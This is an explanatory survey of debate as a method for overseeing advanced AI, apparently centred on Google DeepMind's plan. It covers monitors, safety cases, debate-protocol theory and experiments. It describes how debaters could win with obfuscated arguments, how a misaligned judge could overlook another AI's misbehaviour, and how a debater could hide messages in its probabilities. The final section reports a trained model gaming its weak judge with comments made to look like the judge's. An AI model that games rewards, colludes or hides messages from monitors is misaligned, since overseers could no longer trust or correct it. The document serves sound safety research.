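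Interpretability might provide such a method. Shah and colleagues suggest giving debaters interpretability tools, so that one could support an accusation of dishonesty with evidence from the other's internals. But they call the field "still quite nascent" and treat it as support for the other safeguards. And if Alice loses during training whenever a tool detects a lie, she may learn to lie in ways the tool does not detect, and developers could then no longer trust it when they inspect the finished model. Their general advice is to use different techniques for training a model and for checking it afterwards.

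Albanie told Filan that the company kept investing in interpretability partly because the benefits would be very large if it worked. He was also not convinced that researchers had tried hard enough to find its limits.

A model may also have a good reason for its answer that nobody can express briefly. Shah and colleagues mention patterns in large datasets and concepts learned from experience that have no short description. For example, an AI that has processed millions of payments might flag one as fraudulent because it resembles earlier frauds in hundreds of small ways. No single resemblance proves much, and a list of them all would not help a judge. This problem differs from that of obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that nobody can find, because the model's reasoning here may contain no error.

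Shah and colleagues say that amplified oversight should take these reasons into account but do not explain how debate could do so. Leike's answer to a similar problem at OpenAI was to discard work that people could not rigorously evaluate. Google DeepMind's goal is more ambitious because its ideal judge would also benefit from the AI's unspoken knowledge.

### Cheaper judges and doubtful cases

Debating every action would take too much compute in training, and even more once the model is in use. Shah and colleagues therefore want most actions to be assessed by AI judges that need less compute. These judges will usually be weaker than the AI they oversee and less accurate than a full debate, so they need to recognise when they are unsure and pass the case on. Amplified oversight is the last stage, so it has to reach a reliable verdict without further guidance.

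A made-up example shows why this arrangement is attractive. If an AI takes a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and debating each action costs $1, debating them all would cost $1 million a day. A monitor that costs a tenth of a cent per action could check them all for $1,000. If it flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, about 10,100 actions go to debate. The total cost is then about $11,100, almost 99% less, but the monitor misses five harmful actions.

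Whether the remaining 95 harmful actions are caught depends on the debates. If 20 of them rest on arguments with flaws that can't be located, the judges may approve all 20, even though the low-compute monitor had flagged them. Monitoring would then have failed for the same reason as training. Shah and colleagues say that monitoring should ideally use different techniques from training, because its main purpose is to catch what training missed. Sending the hardest cases to debate works against that aim if training also used debate.

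A judge model that is cheap to run might itself be misaligned and deliberately ignore the bad behaviour of the AI it oversees. Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation of AI, which the company has already aligned, to judge the next. They note that this is less suitable for monitoring, which has to work even when alignment has failed. The forum critic doubted that any existing model was fully aligned and expected each generation to be no better aligned than the last. The co-author thought alignment could either improve or worsen between generations. It could improve because a more capable model could find more situations in which a model would misbehave, and developers could train its successor on those.

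Developers can also test the judge. To protect a misaligned AI, a judge has to overlook the same bad behaviour almost every time. If it reports the behaviour half the time, the chance that ten instances all go unreported is less than 1 in 1,000. Shah and colleagues propose creating examples of bad behaviour by making small changes to real data, then checking that the judge reports them. Similar tests could show how often an honest judge accepts obfuscated arguments, provided the developers already know the conclusions are false.

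### Debating the work of an agent

In most examples of debate, the AI systems argue about a single finished answer. But an agent takes many steps, and what it does next depends on what happened before. The forum critic thought this left debate badly underspecified. The critic could easily see how debate would apply to an agent that wrote a complete plan, waited for people to approve it, and then followed it mechanically. For other agents, the critic asked whether developers would have to interrupt them for regular debates, or would simulate their work and hold debates about what they were doing at random moments.

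The co-author replied that nobody needs to stop the agent, because the debate can take place afterwards. This could work in training, where two AI systems would argue over a record of what the agent did and the verdict would become the agent's reward. One verdict on a long record gives little information about which steps were good, so feedback on individual steps could make training faster.

The co-author expected debate to be used for auditing agents once they were in use. An audit might lead the company to withdraw or retrain a model, but it comes too late to stop the action under review. Shah and colleagues want oversight to catch harmful actions before the AI takes them. That would require faster monitors and access restrictions, or making the agent wait for a debate before any step that people could not reverse. Debate as the co-author described it could therefore help train agents,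 but it would play a smaller part in protecting people from them.

Auditors get many chances to catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. Suppose it regularly uses 200-step arguments that each contain one false step, and the auditors check one random step from each. They would need to check about 460 arguments to have a 90% chance of finding a false step. By then the agent may have done considerable harm, and the auditors would still have to work out whether the error was honest.

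### Four kinds of safety case

Shah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that a model will not cause severe harm through misalignment. The last column of the table is inferred from the rest of their plan.

| Safety case | Argument | Their view in 2025 | What debate could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | Suitable for models at the time, but perhaps not for long | Nothing |
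| Control | If the model produced a harmful output, people would notice and prevent the harm | One of the two most concrete options, along with inability | Verdicts on cases that cheaper monitors cannot settle |
| Incentives | Training favoured the intended goal, so the model should be pursuing it | Hard to show that training covered enough situations | Evidence that honest answers earned more reward than dishonest ones |
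| Understanding | Researchers understand the model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe | Still far off | Little |

Debate fits most naturally into an argument about incentives. If honest debaters reliably win, the developer can say that training rewarded honesty. Obfuscated arguments undermine this claim because training then rewards some lies, so the safety case sketch from the UK AI Security Institute has to assume that there are no such arguments. Goal misgeneralisation can defeat the argument about incentives even if every verdict is correct. Shah and colleagues thought that evidence about incentives might not be enough for a complete safety case, but that it could allow a company to rely less on inability or control.

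Debate could also support an argument about control if it is used to judge suspicious outputs during deployment. Shah and colleagues point out that supervision in training and monitoring in deployment may use similar methods but contribute to different safety cases. A company could then present two arguments that seem independent but share a weakness, because obfuscated arguments that fool the judge in training may also fool a similar judge in deployment.

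Developers could look for that weakness before they rely on either argument. In a control evaluation, a team takes charge of the AI and tries to cause harm despite the safeguards. If the safeguards include debate, the team could try to get a harmful output approved with an obfuscated argument. Shah and colleagues caution that stress tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at proving that none exist, since the testers may not think of an attack that would work.

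### Planning for the next few generations

The plan covers AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, so they concentrated on methods that a company could quickly add to its existing training process. They left new risks from superintelligence for later work.

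The plan relies on an assumption Google DeepMind calls approximate continuity. If computing power and research effort increase gradually, general AI capabilities should not make large sudden jumps. The company can then prepare for capabilities that might appear over "the next several scales" and keep testing its methods as models improve, without needing a method that would work for an AI of any capability.

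Debate therefore does not have to work forever. Leike had defended recursive reward modelling at OpenAI in much the same way. Gradual progress gives developers time to react to a failure, but only if they notice it. Obfuscated arguments make it difficult to tell when debate is about to stop working, because a judge who accepts one sees nothing wrong. Tests with known answers could reveal the problem, but good tests become harder to write as AI systems surpass human abilities.

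The assumption also puts no limit on how fast progress can be in calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, several gradual steps could happen within weeks. Filan asked Albanie what would happen if the company needed new safeguards every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie answered that the company would have to reassess the risks more and more often, and that AI would have to do much of the safety work. Albanie added that progress would have to stop if the company could not become confident enough that the next step was safe. Albanie was explaining the logic of the approach, and did not point to a commitment that would force the company to stop.

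### Comparison with the OpenAI and Anthropic plans

Shah and colleagues considered their approach most similar to Anthropic's 2023 strategy, but with much more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. Of the oversight methods, Google DeepMind concentrates on debate. It gives interpretability a supporting role, whereas Anthropic had wanted it as a separate check. If debate rewards a model for false arguments, Google DeepMind's plan therefore depends more on containing the model than on examining its internals.

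They saw a clearer difference from OpenAI's 2022 plan, which aimed to automate alignment research. They agreed that AI should do this research when it can, but saw automation as a way to speed up the work, not as the main goal. Filan suggested to Albanie that DeepMind's plan would still rely heavily on automated safety research if AI progress accelerated. Albanie agreed that the plan would move closer to that approach as development sped up.

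Google DeepMind's staff would then have to review long arguments from AI systems doing research, as OpenAI's staff would under the 2022 plan. The company would have to rely more on debate or another form of amplified oversight, with less time to check the results.

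## New debate protocols meant to stop unlocatable flaws from winning

Google DeepMind chose debate partly because researchers can study it mathematically before superhuman AI exists. Experiments can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with known answers, but a proof about the rules of debate can cover questions of any difficulty if its assumptions hold for real debaters and judges. A company that relies on debate therefore needs to know those assumptions, especially whether the proofs still require an honest debater who can find every flaw.

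Google DeepMind researchers wrote one of the main papers on this theory alone, and wrote others with people from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities.

### What a limited judge can settle

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory a computer needs grows as the question gets longer. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Exponential time grows much faster, for example by doubling with every added symbol. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and worked out which questions it could settle with different kinds of help. Barnes and Christiano added the last row of this table in 2020.

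| Class | Problems in the class | Help the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time | None |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | One AI that proposes a solution |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Two AI systems that debate perfectly |
| NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long | Two perfect debaters, with cross-examination |

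Counting prime numbers shows how debate can handle problems beyond NP. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Bob knows that the upper half has only 73, so he picks that half and Alice has to split it again. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and whether Alice's figures add up.

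For a range that ends at a 600-digit number, the same debate would take about 2,000 rounds, but Bob would have to know the exact count in each half, which no real computer could work out. Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Cross-examination is meant to stop debaters from changing their story. Bob can question a separate copy of Alice that has not seen the rest of the debate, so the copy cannot adapt its answer to Bob's argument. Alice's answers then have to fit a single consistent solution. That solution can be far too long to write down, because Bob only has to ask about the parts that contradict each other.

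The judge needs to read very little. In one protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation and Bob points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 for the step's location, one for its result and two for its inputs. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities, proved that a similarly small amount of reading is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. However, their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge can read so little because Bob knows exactly which step is wrong, but he doesn't know this when the argument is obfuscated.

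### Honest debaters with realistic limits

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, dropped the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. Under its rules, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

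Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads the steps and stops the debate at one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find the faulty step because he can see every step and predict what a person would say about each one.

People may disagree about some steps, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. For these steps, Alice gives the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob objects, the judge tests her figure by collecting many human judgements. The number needed doesn't depend on the length of the contract, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with constants that imply around 20 million judgements for one objection, even in the most favourable case. Researchers rarely try to minimise the constants in proofs like this, so a practical version might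 need far fewer judgements.

The bigger drawback is that the AI has to write out its full argument. If it has written a large program, it would have to explain why every part works, in enough detail to answer every reasonable objection in advance. Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscated arguments by giving up the main attraction of the original game, which is that the debaters spell out only the part they disagree about.

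### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, two months after Google DeepMind published its plan, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras of Google DeepMind and Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed prover-estimator debate, which keeps this attraction. In the original game, Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob has to pick the false one. In the new version, Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, she can't reliably do that.

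The game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice receives a small starting reward, which is larger on average when Bob thinks her answer is likely.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims that would settle it.
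3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. He has to cover combinations too, for example by saying that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.
4. A program draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
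5. Alice picks one of the sub-claims, and the game returns to step 2 with that sub-claim and the probability Bob gave it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the chosen sub-claim. Alice again gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Her gain in each round is:

gain = stake × direction × (new answer − Bob's earlier probability)

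The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The new answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ each round, so that the human verdict at the end counts most.

### The game with numbers

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and everyone agrees that it does if most of nine trials are sound and show a benefit. Six of the trials meet both conditions, so Alice correctly answers yes. A person can check any one trial. With ρ set to 3, the starting reward is worth up to 1/9, the stake when Alice splits the claim is 1/3, and the stake for the human verdict is 1.

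If Bob is honest, he gives the claim a probability of 100% and Alice earns 1/9, or about 0.111. If he says 20% instead, her starting reward falls to 0.022 on average. Alice then says that 20% is too low and lists the nine trials, which leaves Bob with two main options.

He can tell the truth about the trials, which then imply that the answer is yes. That is 80 percentage points above his earlier 20%, so Alice gains 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.267. Or he can stand by his 20% by saying there is an 80% chance that two of the six good trials, chosen at random, are flawed. This lowers his probability that any given good trial is sound from 100% to 73%. Alice picks one of them, a person confirms that it is sound, and she gains 0.267 from that trial instead.

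| Bob's play | Starting reward | Gain when Alice splits the claim | Gain from the human verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Says 20%, then tells the truth about the trials | 0.022 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Says 20%, then casts doubt on the good trials | 0.022 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.289 |

Bob loses more by lying, whichever way he does it.

Now suppose that the drug doesn't work and Alice says it does. She gives an obfuscated argument with 20 essential steps. One step is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0%. He then says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each step is 95% likely to be true. The argument fails in every case he allows, which is consistent with his 0%, so Alice gains nothing by splitting the claim into steps.

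She still has to pick a step. If she says that 95% is too low, a person will confirm the step 19 times out of 20, and she gains 0.05 each time but loses 0.95 the other time. Her average gain is zero, but she would have gained 0.111 by giving the true answer.

The example also shows why Bob has to give combinations. If the program treated the 20 steps as independent, all of them would be true in 36% of draws. This would contradict Bob's 0%, and Alice would receive about 0.12 for a false claim.

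### What the theorem promises

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a lower limit on what an honest Alice can earn and an upper limit on what any Alice can earn against a good Bob. If the debaters split claims *d* times, the limits are:

honest Alice, on a suitable question: average reward ≥ 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

any Alice, across many questions: average reward ≤ (share she answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + a small error

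In the drug example, *d* is 1, so the honest reward is 1/9. If Alice answers 90% of questions correctly, her average reward is at most 0.1 plus the small error. Developers could therefore use her average reward to judge whether training had worked, without knowing the right answers.

The lower limit requires that Alice can answer every sub-claim she introduces and that she splits each claim in a stable way. A split is stable if, when each sub-claim has a chance of at most *e* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × *e*. This keeps small doubts about the sub-claims from adding up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

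The nine trials meet this condition with ρ = 3. Overturning the majority takes flaws in two of the six good trials, so Bob had to make each good trial about 27% doubtful to make the conclusion 80% doubtful. The 20-step argument has a ρ of 20 and does not meet the condition, because 5% doubt about each step can make the conclusion certain to fail.

A sound 20-step argument is just as unstable. If Alice uses one to defend a true claim, Bob can say the claim is false and one unknown step is wrong. When a person confirms the step she picks, Alice gains only 0.05. Bob would have lost 0.111 by telling the truth, so he does better by lying. The rules therefore fail to reward some true answers that both debaters know. This failure is on the safe side, because the upper limit on how much Alice can gain by lying doesn't depend on stability.

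Alice can't avoid this by repeatedly splitting a long argument in half. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but narrowing a 200-step argument to one step takes eight splits, and these factors multiply to 2⁸, or 256. The method saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims at each split, as with the trials.

Unlike Leike's rule of discarding work that people cannot rigorously evaluate, the stability condition has a definite test, which doesn't require anyone to find a flaw. But the condition excludes a lot of good reasoning, including most mathematical proofs, which fail if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check such arguments and keeping prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

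### Gaps between the proof and a training run

The theorem shows that for any strategy of Alice's, a suitable Bob exists, but it does not provide a way to build one. In the proof, Bob's probabilities improve step by step until Alice can no longer tell them from the truth. Each step uses the true answers, which nobody would have, so training would have to produce an equally good estimator another way.

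Bob may also need a lot of computing power. The proven upper limit on his work is multiplied by 8 for each sub-claim in a split, or by about 134 million for nine trials. The limit may be far higher than necessary, but as it stands, the guarantee is practical only if Alice uses a few sub-claims at a time.

The order in which the players learn also matters, because the proof concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a critic who has adapted to her current strategy. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments used written critiques instead of probabilities, so they provide little evidence about this protocol.

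The original main theorem also contained an error, caused by how the researchers had defined stability. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and fixed it, and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision. The most promising theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments had rested on a faulty proof for about a year. Such an error is less likely in the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, because its authors also wrote one of its main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

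### The October 2026 protocol

The same three university researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler game for the same class of problems. In their protocol (Li et al.), Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favoring those that matter most, and Alice must defend it the same way. At the last level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

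Bob never has to know which sub-claim is false, or even estimate how likely each one is to be true. Suppose Alice says that six of the nine trials support the drug when at most four do. At least two of her six must be wrong, so a random pick among them exposes her at least one time in three. If each trial is itself the subject of a debate with the same sensitivity, the chance falls to one in nine, and 20 debates are enough to catch her with 90% probability. In general, one debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least:

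1 ÷ ρ^d

With five levels of splitting and ρ = 3, reaching 90% takes about 560 debates, whereas checking every branch would take 59,049 human judgements.

The new game improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average over a range of questions, so Alice could get away with a lie on particular questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by following the honest rules whatever the other does. Bob can follow the same simple procedure against every Alice, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

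They also proved that no other rules can do much better under the same conditions. If each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and people's judgements can be obtained only one at a time, any method that is right 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d judgements, or 195 in the five-level example.

The protocol still assumes that Alice can find a stable way to split every claim and answer each sub-claim correctly. It also assumes that everyone agrees beforehand on how the sub-claims determine the conclusion, and that the person at the end judges correctly. The lower bound suggests that cleverer rules of the same kind won't help with sensitive arguments. Li and colleagues think progress might come from using Bob's ability to solve the problem more, or from knowing something about human judgement beyond the answers people give.

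### Is a second debater necessary?

Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The judge asks the prover a series of partly random questions that are very likely to expose a lie. But the judge needs an exact mathematical description of the whole task, and nobody has one for human judgement. The method fails when part of the task is a black box that the judge can only query. Debate still works with such a black box, which is a large part of its appeal to theorists.

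*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents a method that needs only one AI in some of these cases. The three MIT researchers object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which has an incentive to be truthful. Their alternative works when a task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the human answers change. The judge can then spot-check a sample. If the result can withstand errors in 1% of the answers, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks, and that number does not grow in proportion to the length of the task.

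Robustness is closely related to stability, and Li and colleagues show that it is a special case of their own condition on a single split. One AI and a careful judge might therefore be enough for some of the arguments where debate is now protected against obfuscation. But the two methods don't cover exactly the same problems, because Chen and colleagues' method needs a complete description of the calculation at the start, apart from the human answers, whereas Alice can construct her argument during the debate.

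### Correct verdicts with a hidden aim

Even in a debate that always reaches the right verdict, debaters can choose which true evidence to present. Holland and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice can prove it in several ways. If she also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, she can choose the evidence that suggests it. Bob has no false statement to attack, and the judge ends up blaming poor maintenance even though nobody debated the cause.

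A mathematical test of this idea uses doubly-efficient debate. Alice encodes a hidden yes-or-no message by shifting each of her probabilities slightly up for yes or slightly down for no. Bob and the judge have to tolerate small errors, so a small enough shift hardly affects her chance of winning. A single shifted probability reveals almost nothing, but over a long debate the message becomes clear. If Alice halves the shift, she needs about four times as many steps to convey the same amount of information.

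Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a pattern of small errors in the same direction. If the run of steps is long enough, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her probabilities by more than a set amount wins less than 1% of the time. The change gives the judge more work and addresses only this trick, so Alice could still choose which true facts about the bridge to present.

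This freedom could matter a great deal for a company whose AI does alignment research, because the AI could defend only correct results and still steer its human colleagues towards some research directions and away from others.

### Can debaters learn to play this well?

Most of the theory is about whether a winning honest strategy exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two debaters who don't initially know how the judge decides could learn such a strategy. The researchers, from the Vector Institute and other Canadian institutions, count the wrong answers that Alice, one of the debaters, gives while learning.

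They find that training Bob to minimize his worst-case losses, the obvious goal, can fail. If Alice is always right and argues perfectly, Bob loses every round whatever he does, so by this measure all his strategies are equally good, including never objecting. In one simple example, Alice has a one in four chance of starting with a wrong answer and a weak argument. If she does and Bob never objects, she keeps winning and never improves. The remedy is to count against Bob only the rounds he could have won. Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average in the same example.

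Competition can make debaters less accurate even when they have the better goal. Lechner and colleagues constructed a case in which competing debaters can get half of all questions wrong, however long they train, while two debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. The researchers take this as a reason to explore cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters both aim to find the right answer, and debate is meant for models that may not.

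A few wrong verdicts can also lead the debaters to make many more mistakes. In ordinary online learning, a learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of errors in the feedback, but in some debate problems it never falls that far. If the debaters would make ten mistakes on a problem with a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts could lead them to make on the order of 1,000. Alice and Bob never see the true answers, so they can't easily tell which verdicts to distrust.

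These artificial examples show what can happen, not what usually happens. Lechner and colleagues also object more generally to the complexity results. They think an AI's advantage over people will probably come from what it has learned about the world, not from an ability to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. If so, proofs about computing power leave out much of what makes such a system hard to supervise.

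### What a safety case would need

The debate safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues gives a way to measure how much of a safety argument these protocols provide. They based it on prover-estimator debate a month before the first version of that protocol came out. For debate to support the argument that an AI doing research is safe, all of the following would have to be true.

| Condition | Where it stood in late 2026 |
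|---|---|
| Training brings both debaters close to their best play | Unproven. A model might avoid trying some strong arguments so that training cannot reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues knew of no reliable way to rule this out |
| False arguments with unlocatable flaws do not win | Proved for two protocols, under their assumptions |
| Most of the questions that matter have stable arguments | Unknown. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence to offer |
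| The human verdicts, or an AI's imitation of them, have no serious systematic errors | Not established, and among the parts they expected to be hardest |
| The AI stays as honest in use as it was in training | Depends on continuing to debate and retrain while the AI is in use |
| The setting can tolerate the errors that remain | Plausible for research in a sealed data centre, but not where one mistake could be disastrous |

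The new protocols mainly satisfy the second condition, and they make the third necessary. A company could prove that obfuscated arguments lose and still find that debate rejects most of the research it wants to use.

The fourth condition may be stricter than the sketch suggests. Buhl and colleagues expected judges' random mistakes to even out over training, so they worried only about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues found cases in which even randomly placed wrong verdicts cause more mistakes than there were wrong verdicts. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training is this sensitive.

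For important outputs, such as a finished research paper, the sketch also has the developer hold several debates and use the output only if it wins them all. Repeating the debate works well against a lie that one random pick may miss, as in the game that Li and colleagues designed. It doesn't help if the judges share a mistaken belief, because the output can then win every debate for the same wrong reason.

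## What experiments with debate have shown

When Google DeepMind chose debate as its main oversight method in April 2025, experiments had given the method only modest support. Debate had often helped judges who could not see the evidence, but had done little for those who could. Researchers have since tested it on much stronger models, and in 2026 they showed that it can reduce reward hacking during training.

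### Hidden texts and visible problems

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters can read the text but the judge can't, which is meant to imitate an AI that knows more than its overseer. In *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people read arguments for two answers, one right and one wrong. The arguments did not make them significantly more accurate.

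Later studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' mistakes in the 2023 study's consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

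Three studies from 2024 used language models as debaters. One was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, extended the range of tasks to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images.

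| Study | Debaters | Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, and GPT-4 | People | Consultancy | Debate helped when people debated, but not when GPT-4 did |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Weaker models, and people | Consultancy | Debate helped, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate |
| Arnesen and colleagues | A model trained to win debates | A model trained to judge them | The debater before training | The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points |
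| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Language models | Weaker models | Consultancy, and asking the judge directly | Debate was no significant improvement on asking directly when the judge had the same information |

Khan's group and the Google DeepMind group reached different conclusions largely because their judges had different information. If the question is why a character in a story left home, a judge who can't read the story has to guess, so a debater can help a great deal by quoting the sentence that gives the reason. A judge with a mathematics problem already has all the information the debaters have, so they can only help it reason better.

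The baselines differed too. Julian Michael, who worked on two of these studies, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Khan's AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy easy for debate to beat. The Google DeepMind researchers also let the AI choose which answer to defend. Weak judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when the AI chose the correct answer, but much worse when it chose the wrong one, which is the case that matters most for safety.

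Experiments that hide a text from the judge don't test well how debate handles flaws the honest debater can't locate, because the honest debater knows which sentence refutes the lie and can quote it. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) has the same limitation, since it hid a picture from the judge, which had to rely on the debaters' descriptions.

### When a critic helps a judge who sees everything

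In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions in which debate helps even when the judge can see the whole task. One AI wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, a critic argued for or against the answer, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the first AI defended its answer without a critic. The researchers scored judges on recognising both right and wrong answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

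| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

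Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. This is useful in training, because approving a wrong answer reinforces bad behaviour, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The critics could often give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed. A critic facing an obfuscated argument might also be better than the judge at recognising a false conclusion, but it would have no specific error to show the judge.

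A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. These tasks are therefore a weak test of the original game's main mechanism, in which many rounds narrow a long argument to one step that the judge can check.

### Human and AI judges

People may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each human judge chose between two statements, read a short debate about them, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

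Accuracy among people who read a debate improved clearly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, though it started below the 50% expected from guessing. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When identical judges discussed a case, those in the minority switched answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Google DeepMind's plan uses AI judges for most decisions, so the company would need to test each judge model with debates before relying on it.

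Human judges do not always benefit from debate either. Shah and colleagues cite mostly negative findings from a 2024 study by Rein, in which language models debated code before human judges with no coding experience.

### Training with debate

Debate is a training method, so its main benefit might appear only after a model has had time to learn its judge's weaknesses. In 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues tested this with a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

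| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weak judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the weak judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. It raised peak accuracy by only two percentage points, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas it declined without debate. This matters when nobody has the correct answers, because developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

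Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. By 60% of the way through training, she did this in almost every answer. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to complain about trivial ambiguities in the question. He complained even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

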